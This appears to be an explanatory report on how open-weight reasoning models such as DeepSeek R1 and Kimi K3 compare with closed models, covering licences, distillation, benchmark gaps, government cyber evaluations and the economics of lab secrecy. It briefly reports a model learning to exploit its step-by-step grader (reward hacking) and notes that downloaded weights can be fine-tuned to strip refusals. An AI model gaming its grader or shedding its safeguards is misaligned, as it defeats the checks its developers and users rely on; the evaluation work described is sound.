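# How open-weight reasoning models that match closed ones change competition between AI labs

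## What does an open-weight release give to rivals?

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it learned in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and others sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep private, while other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2025, a handful of open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, have repeatedly come close to the best closed models on published tests. The effect on competition depends first on what rivals get from a release, which varies considerably from one release to the next.

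Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The text a model writes as it does this is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and often includes false starts and corrections. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, followed with R1 on 20 January 2025.

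### Using a service and holding the weights

A customer of a closed model sends text to servers run by the developer or a partner and gets text back. Programs do this through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. The developer sets the price, keeps the logs and decides how much of the model's reasoning trace to share. It can also refuse a customer, change the model or retire it. Anyone who has the weights can make all of these decisions themselves.

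DeepSeek offered R1 both through its own service and as downloadable weights. Mok points out in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the service stores users' data in China under Chinese law. But within days, the search company Perplexity was running its own copy of R1 on servers in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft and Nvidia had added the model to their catalogues. None of them needed DeepSeek's servers to run the model, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies.

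A rival that has the weights still needs enough hardware to run them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's instructions for running it assume 16 of Nvidia's H800 data-centre chips. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has over a trillion parameters and takes up more than 600 gigabytes. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) mentions a hobbyist who ran a compressed version on a personal computer at half a token per second. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Releasing the weights of models this large directly benefits mostly other companies with data centres and those who rent from them. On the day the K3 weights came out, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) counted seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

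### What the package may contain

Every open-weight release gives rivals the model's weights. A rival can run the model, test it on private problems without the developer seeing them, and study its internal workings. It can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on data of its own choosing. Fine-tuning can remove the developer's safeguards, a risk that Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge for their own model in *DeepSeek-R1*. A rival cannot easily work out from the weights how they were produced. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, treat it as an open research question how much a released model reveals about its development or training data.

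An open-weight release also gives rivals the model's reasoning traces. R1 writes its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek promised API customers access to this reasoning in its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. According to Understanding AI, R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show the full chain of thought. An open-weight developer could hardly hide the traces anyway, because people who download the model can run it on their own machines and read them.

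Competitors can train their own models on a reasoning model's traces. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can distill its own models, as DeepSeek did when it made six smaller models from R1, or another developer's, with or without permission.

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. They trained one model on R1's outputs and put another through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns reward for correct answers and has to work out how to reach them. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the model trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the problems on a single attempt, while the other solved 47.0%. It also did better on the comparison's other tests, which covered science, programming and more mathematics.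 However, this is the developer's own experiment at a single model size, and it leaves out the cost of training R1. Guo and colleagues add that going beyond the existing frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Training on a strong model's outputs therefore looks like a cheap way for rivals to catch up, but there is much less reason to think it would put them ahead.

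A rival learns from a technical report what to try and what to avoid. DeepSeek's report describes how the company trained R1, chiefly by rewarding answers that a program could check, and Mercer and colleagues found that it gives more detail about training than developers usually do. The report also describes failures, such as an attempt to reward the model for each correct step of its reasoning. DeepSeek gave this up because steps are hard to define and grade, and the model learned to exploit the grader. A search method borrowed from the Go program AlphaGo failed because text can continue in so many ways. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters also failed, and gains came only with models of 32 billion or more.

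Some of the detail in that list comes from a later edition of the paper, which already cites work building on R1, so rivals may not have had all of it in January 2025. A published failure can also mislead. A group in Hong Kong, whose work Mercer and colleagues describe, soon got clear gains from a different 7-billion-parameter model. Still, a competitor that reads that an idea failed at a well-equipped lab has some reason to use its computing time elsewhere. Moonshot followed the same practice with K3, whose 47-page report covers training techniques, obstacles and the equipment needed to run the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

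The "code" in an open-weight release can mean the programs that run a finished model or the programs that train one. DeepSeek published the code to run R1 but not the code to train it, and within days Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, had started a project to rebuild the training code. With K3, Moonshot released parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast routines for attention (the operation by which a model relates the parts of a text to each other), tools for running AI agents at scale, and a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A lab can use tools like these on its own models, so they may matter even to competitors who have no use for K3's weights.

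Both companies held back training data. DeepSeek describes the data for R1's base model in general terms, as web pages and e-books amounting to 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues state that they release the data for the later stages publicly, but their paper has only "xxx" in place of the address, with a note that the journal's reviewers received the data as an attachment. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Moonshot's documentation for K3 does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how the company collected them, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model to its own customers.

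With the training data, a rival could repeat the training, find out which material produced which skill, and check for planted behaviour or test questions that had slipped in. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted by Understanding AI, says many companies avoid Chinese models partly because they fear compromised outputs. He thinks the models are probably safe, but nobody can rule out compromised outputs without seeing the data. DeepSeek called R1 open source, but Mercer and colleagues decline to call it truly open source because the data is missing.

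The licence determines what rivals may do with the release. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive open-source software licence, and advertised it with the words "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also changed its terms to let API customers train their own models on the API's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Nine days later, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models, which put the two companies on opposite sides over distillation.

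Moonshot has moved away from MIT terms. Its July 2025 licence for K2 added one requirement, that very large commercial products display the model's name. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that requirement and adds a stricter one. A business that sells access to language models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Purely internal use is exempt, so a competing lab may study K3 in-house for free, but a cloud company that wants to undercut Moonshot by selling access to K3 has to negotiate first. Rival labs would probably most like to know whether a model trained on K3's outputs counts as a derivative work, but the licence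 has no clause on this.

By contrast, o1-preview gave competitors very little. OpenAI released no weights, full traces, training code or data, and no account of the method that another lab could have worked from. In the days after R1 came out, Mercer and colleagues noted growing pressure on OpenAI to let users see the reasoning. Rivals could pay to query the model, and they learned that a model trained to reason at length was possible and worth building, which is hard to keep secret once a product is on sale.

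### Parity, and the releases in order

Parity means that an open-weight model scores level with the best closed one on a named test at a named date. DeepSeek's headline for R1, "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", doesn't name a test, though results can differ widely between tests. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but scores less than half as much on another, Program Bench. The date matters because the closed models used for comparison keep changing. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1.

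These are the releases on which most of the evidence about parity rests:

- o1-preview, OpenAI, 12 September 2024. Closed, so no licence to the weights.
- DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek, 20 January 2025. MIT licence.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI, 6 November 2025, the date of the company's own post in TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 acheivement on HLE* (2025). It belongs to the K2 family, for which Moonshot had introduced its modified MIT licence.
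- DeepSeek V4 Pro, from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Both came out in 2026, before Kimi K3.
- Kimi K3, Moonshot AI, weights on 27 July 2026. Kimi K3 License.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI, weights on 4 November 2026. Moonshot's own licence, with conditions on large resellers and large products like those for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

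Moonshot sold access to both of its 2026 models before releasing their weights, starting on 16 July for K3 and 23 October for K3.1 Pro. (Chinese reports put both the service launch and the weight release of K3.1 Pro a day later, presumably because of the time difference.) For eleven or twelve days, competitors could query each model but not host or modify it. DeepSeek launched the R1 service and published the weights on the same day.

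An open-weight release might weaken a lab's reasons for secrecy, because a method is less valuable as a secret once a competitor has published it. It might instead strengthen them, since a lab that publishes nothing can still read the competitor's report and keep its own improvements to itself. The release might also speed up research, because people outside the large labs can study a working model directly instead of guessing how one works. A third possible effect is diffusion, the spread of a capability, or of the ability to produce it, from one lab to others.

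A competing explanation for each of these is that the other labs were about to get there anyway. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Mercer and colleagues record that Moonshot claimed equivalent results on reasoning tasks and had also used reinforcement learning. Given the timing, Moonshot could not have learned how to build its model from R1's weights or the report released with them.

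## How close to parity have open-weight models come?

Researchers usually measure the distance between open-weight and closed models in time. The backward-looking gap is the time from when a closed model first reached a given test score to when an open-weight model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek released R1, so the gap is 130 days for any score that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach.

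The size of the gap depends on which score is used. R1 also matched some of the results of the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. If o1-preview had missed the score in question, the gap is less than seven weeks. However, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes a set of tasks on which neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up with o1. Newer Chinese models such as Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 still hadn't done so eleven months after o1-preview came out.

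The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that covers models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, so it took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1 and release the result. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, which put the best downloadable model at a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier. This second figure grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so the company could build such a model somewhat before others could download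 it.

The forward-looking gap is the time open-weight models will need to match today's best closed model. On 3 December that model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, and nobody can measure the gap until an open-weight model matches it. Past gaps are easier to measure. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Progress Index by 4 November, so open-weight developers needed at most 148 days to match it.

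*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) extended the trend lines of American and Chinese models in July 2026 to estimate the forward-looking gap. It projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched that April, and put the backward-looking gap of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about five months. The forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one when the leaders improve faster than the followers. It is also much less certain, because it depends on both trends continuing.

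### What the general indexes show

A single test covers a narrow set of skills, so several estimates use indexes that combine many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As scaling01 explains, the ECI gives each model a number for its ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch chooses the values that best predict all the observed scores. This lets it compare models that weren't run on the same tests.

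Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

The scores of individual models are quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6 (158.2). The gap between two models should be less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest, because the models share many tests and their errors are probably related. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source,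 gives Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap as 7 to 11 points.

The Intelligence Index, also from Artificial Analysis, produces much shorter gaps. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index when Moonshot launched it, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and it does not adjust for how difficult each test is, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. The ECI figure is also uncertain, because Epoch had not yet scored K3 and scaling01 computed a preliminary score of 155.5 from the few results available. The blogger thezvi made a similar estimate by judgement in *On Kimi K3*, putting the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

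The research nonprofit METR estimates a third measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fitted trends to METR's data and found a gap of 4.4 months between open-weight and closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch's.

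All these estimates concern the largest open-weight models, which few people can run. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. For a small company with its own hardware, the gap is therefore much longer than four months.

### Developers' scores and outside tests

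Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The selection favoured vision and agent tasks, which 24 of the benchmarks covered. It included little advanced mathematics and nothing on cybersecurity, biology or very long documents.

The test conditions were also uneven. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports Moonshot's warning that some answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from another model, because Anthropic's service sometimes redirects requests. Restrictions on cyber topics may also have affected GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 ran at maximum effort, which according to thezvi typically means using many more tokens than Fable or Sol in similar tests. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed both models overall.

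Independent testing removes some of these problems, but developers can still train towards a test whose questions are public, either by accident, when the questions turn up in text collected from the web, or on purpose, by adjusting a model until its score goes up. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks looked for this effect by separating nine public tests from eight private ones. For each test, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The gap was about four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. On both kinds, it was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

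The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its models cross thresholds early. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through other companies instead of the developers' own services, and faulty settings at those companies can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing.

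The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running them on rented servers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way after the model's release in April 2026. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the setup, then ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles.

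Like Epoch, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

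Other measures put the same model much closer to the frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb looked up the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. DeepSeek gave its own estimate in its technical paper, and the Council on Foreign Relations quotes that estimate in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Basis of the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Roughly level with | Gap |
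|---|---|---|
| Scores that DeepSeek reported, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Most of the eight-month gap comes from three of CAISI's tests. V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, 46% against 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. The two models were closer on a school mathematics competition, where V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100%, and on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, where V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5.

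CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any by their results, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests after seeing a Chinese model do badly on them. The weighting is still open to dispute. CAISI counts its five fields equally, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the only test of abstract reasoning, count for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Outsiders can't check the PortBench result, because CAISI has kept the tasks private. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, longer than the two months that CAISI derived from DeepSeek's scores, so the developer and the government tester disagreed less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

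CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter gap for the next leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Open-weight developers' apparent two-month gain between April and June may partly reflect a difference in testing, because the results listed for GLM-5.2 include no abstract-reasoning test, and abstract reasoning was one of V4 Pro's weakest fields.

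GLM-5.2 came closer to closed models on a public coding test than on a private one. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test that the company vals.ai ran under the same conditions for every model, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7, according to Tom's Hardware. On PortBench, a private test, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

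Training towards public tests would explain this, but the length of the tasks might too. Rewriting a whole program takes longer than most public coding problems, and open-weight models may be worse at long tasks. They also do badly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public, so the secrecy of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on cybersecurity, partly because how far they trail closed models affects how long restrictions on closed models can be useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The institute measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

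Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that across 70 British evaluations of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. CAISI, using different tests, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6. The British institute then ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to combine many steps into a complete attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out.

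Later estimates fall near the upper end of this range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a gap of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, based on how long human experts need for the tasks a model can complete.

K3 was larger than any of these models and had come close to the best closed models on general tests. The British and American institutes tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. The main exercise in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert around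 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable released closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten.

The institutes also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the target machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2% and raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness. K3 never ran its own code on the target machine, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

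These results show a large difference in ability, but it doesn't convert neatly into a lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score has wide error bars because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. K3's one success therefore shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network once it has a foothold, but is much weaker evidence of what it can do against well-defended ones.

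The token limit may also have held K3 back. Each attempt on the cyber range could use up to 100 million tokens, and K3 tends to use many tokens for a given task, so it may have run out while still making progress. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, was given a budget of 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But a higher limit would also help closed models, so it would not necessarily narrow the gap. CAISI's general reply to such objections is that it controls token budgets and the surrounding software so that the models' results can be compared.

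The institutes switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many cyber requests, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. For someone outside the labs who wants help with an attack, the closed models' practical advantage is therefore smaller than the institutes measured, and the open-weight model may even be more useful.

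It is harder to say whether open-weight models are catching up in general. The British tests show the gap narrowing on cyber tasks. On the Progress Index, Raschka's figures show the lag falling from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Epoch's estimate of the general gap rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks showed the gap growing on both public and private tests. These results differ partly because the measures include different releases. Epoch's estimate and the 17-benchmark comparison both predate K3.

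### Closed models that nobody outside can test

Every estimate measures the gap from the date a closed model becomes available, but its developer had the model earlier. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01, citing the company's documentation, notes that employees had been able to use it since 24 February. If the February version was already as good as the launched one, measuring from the launch date would understate by six weeks how far behind Anthropic a matching open-weight model was.

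Open-weight developers also have models ready before they release them. Moonshot must have finished K3 some time before it began selling access to it, and even longer before it published the weights. The true gap between labs therefore depends on the difference between open and closed labs' release delays. Closed labs probably wait longer, since they do more safety testing and sometimes withhold a model altogether. scaling01 thinks the testing alone could add a month to the gap. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

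In July 2026 scaling01 went further, and argued that K3 only seemed to have caught up because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their next generation of models. scaling01 predicted that talk of catching up would end once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. On Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 within 64 days of its release. That counts against the prediction, although the Progress Index comes from the same company as the index that scaling01 thinks overrates Chinese models. The Progress Index also doesn't show how long Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 before releasing it to customers.

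### Parity by type of task

Open-weight models have matched closed ones, or very nearly, on school competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. In late 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 93.1% of the problems on one advanced school mathematics test, slightly more than GPT-5, which was three months older. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on another such test, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. But these tests have become too easy to separate the best models, which may differ in ability even when their scores are similar.

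On harder mathematics, K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's most advanced tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Epoch has also found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Open-weight models have had their clearest success in web page design. In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 ranked first in Code Arena: Frontend, where people compare pages produced by different models. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5, and finished ahead of every closed model in the ranking. Because the ranking is based on human preferences, K3 could not have won by memorising answers. The result may not be a good guide to other kinds of programming, since voters can see how a page looks and behaves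 but not how easy its code is to maintain.

The evidence on programming more broadly is mixed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores show parity with current closed models on a demanding test, but they are the developer's own figures. No open-weight model has come close to parity in the government tests of rewriting whole programs or carrying out long cyberattacks.

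Open-weight models reach parity first on tasks that are short, easy to check and familiar from public tests. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up", according to the newsletter Interconnects. That matters to a lab competing to have the most capable model, but a customer who only needs tasks that open-weight models already do well has little reason to care.

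## When does secrecy pay, and when does publishing?

A lab that finds a better way to train reasoning models can keep the method secret so that competitors take longer to catch up, or publish it and gain in other ways, such as by attracting researchers. When an open-weight model matches the lab's own, the lab learns that its competitors can find good methods quickly, copy them quickly, or both. Finding and copying affect the value of secrecy differently.

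### A simple calculation

The following formula is an illustration and not an estimate for any real lab. Secrecy is worth

m(L − L′) − c,

where m is the extra profit the lab makes from each month of lead over its competitors, L is the length of the lead in months if it keeps the method secret, L′ is the length if it publishes, and c is what secrecy costs. A secretive lab may lose researchers who want to publish, customers who want to inspect what they buy, and improvements that outsiders would have made.

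Suppose m is $500 million and c is $1 billion. If the lab would stay ahead for eight months with secrecy and three without it, the five extra months are worth $2.5 billion, and secrecy leaves the lab $1.5 billion better off after costs. But if competitors would rediscover the method after four months anyway, secrecy adds only one month, and the lab ends up $0.5 billion worse off than if it had published. At these values, secrecy pays only if it extends the lead by more than two months.

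A lab has to decide whether to publish before it knows how fast its competitors will be. If it puts the probability of early rediscovery at p, secrecy has an expected value of 1.5 − 2p billion dollars, so secrecy pays if p is below 75%. One surprising release therefore needn't change a lab's policy. DeepSeek and Moonshot both announced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on 20 January 2025. Together, the announcements were a better reason to raise p than either alone, because they suggested that the method wasn't very hard to find.

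Some disclosures, such as reasoning traces, let competitors copy a model's abilities by distillation, without discovering anything themselves. A competitor still needs a good base model, enough hardware and some experience with distillation. A slow competitor may gain almost nothing from the traces, while a fast one could use them to catch up within weeks. Faster competitors shorten L′ in this case, which makes hiding the traces more valuable.

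The leads in this table are invented, and m and c are the same as before:

| What the lab could disclose | Competitors | Lead if hidden | Lead if disclosed | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Slow | 8 months | 3 months | +$1.5 billion |
| Training method | Fast | 4 months | 3 months | −$0.5 billion |
| Reasoning traces | Slow | 8 months | 7 months | −$0.5 billion |
| Reasoning traces | Fast | 4 months | 1 month | +$0.5 billion |

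A lab should hide its method and show its models' reasoning traces when competitors are slow, but publish the method and hide the traces when they are fast. Parity between open and closed models can therefore make the same lab more open about its methods and more secretive about its models' outputs. But hiding the traces only helps if competitors need them. If they could reach the same level on their own within a month, the lab would take on the drawbacks of secrecy without gaining an advantage.

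Weights are an extreme case, because a competitor that downloads them can use the model the same day. If publishing the weights would immediately end a lead that would otherwise last four months, keeping them private is worth $1 billion at these values. So a leading lab could reasonably publish its training method but keep its weights private.

Parity may also lower m, the value of each month of lead. If an open-weight model does most customers' work well enough, fewer of them will pay extra for the leader's model. If m is $200 million, secrecy that costs $1 billion must add five months to the lead to break even.

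### What a lab can earn from published research

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers why companies would pay for research that anyone can use. He starts from an argument, dating back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that a temporary monopoly raises prices but gives companies a reason to invest in new ideas. If every developer had to publish, they might all invest less.

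Bostrom thinks several incentives would remain. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first has a short monopoly even after publishing it, which is why L′ is usually above zero. A company can also profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a software company may give its software away and sell technical support for it. Original research also builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's results. This gives a company a reason to do research even if the results become public, though not a reason to publish them.

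Bostrom's argument about recruitment gives labs a reason to publish. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because their papers show other employers what they can do. Bostrom expects this to matter most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their skill. A lab that wants to hire them may have to publish some of its work even if it doesn't care about scientific progress. However, it can let them publish papers without releasing any weights.

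Bostrom distinguishes a general rule that pushes all developers towards openness from one developer's decision to be more open. He is unsure whether a general rule would speed up progress or slow it down, but he thinks a single developer's decision probably speeds it up, because it leaves other companies' incentives mostly intact. However, he cites one economic model in which free innovation crowds out so much commercial innovation that growth falls. Open-weight releases are individual decisions, but a closed lab that expects some follower to publish an equivalent model every few months is in much the same position as under a general rule, because its monopoly will soon end whatever it does.

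When Bostrom's paper came out in 2017, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI research, and he could assume that software costs very little to share and use. A model as large as Kimi K3 still costs little to share, but it is expensive to run.

### When customers can switch models

Publishing can also help a lab's customers switch to a competitor. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using an economic model with three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to an AI model and chooses its fee and how open to make the model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model to its product and pays the fee for each use. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee, and the deployer picks whichever model earns it more.

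Openness (η) covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including documentation, tools, weights and licence terms. In the first period, the deployer pays aQ²/(1 + η) to adapt the incumbent's model to quality Q, where a sets the general level of costs. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer builds a better product, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more fees.

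By the second period, the deployer has experience with the incumbent's model. This divides its cost of adapting that model further by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning. The deployer loses this advantage if it switches. But some of what the incumbent published, such as configurations and adaptation tools, also helps with the entrant's model and divides the cost of adapting it by 1 + η. Otherwise the two offers are now the same, since both developers charge the low fee and open their models fully. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if

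kQ ≥ η,

where Q and η are the first-period values. In other words, it stays if its experience with the incumbent's model saves it at least as much as the incumbent's publications save it on the entrant's.

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much revenue, so it charges a high fee, opens its model fully to encourage use, and accepts that the deployer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. When learning is stronger, the incumbent keeps the high fee but publishes much less, so that the deployer stays (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee so that the deployer uses the model more and gains enough experience to stay, even though the incumbent publishes more (Dominate).

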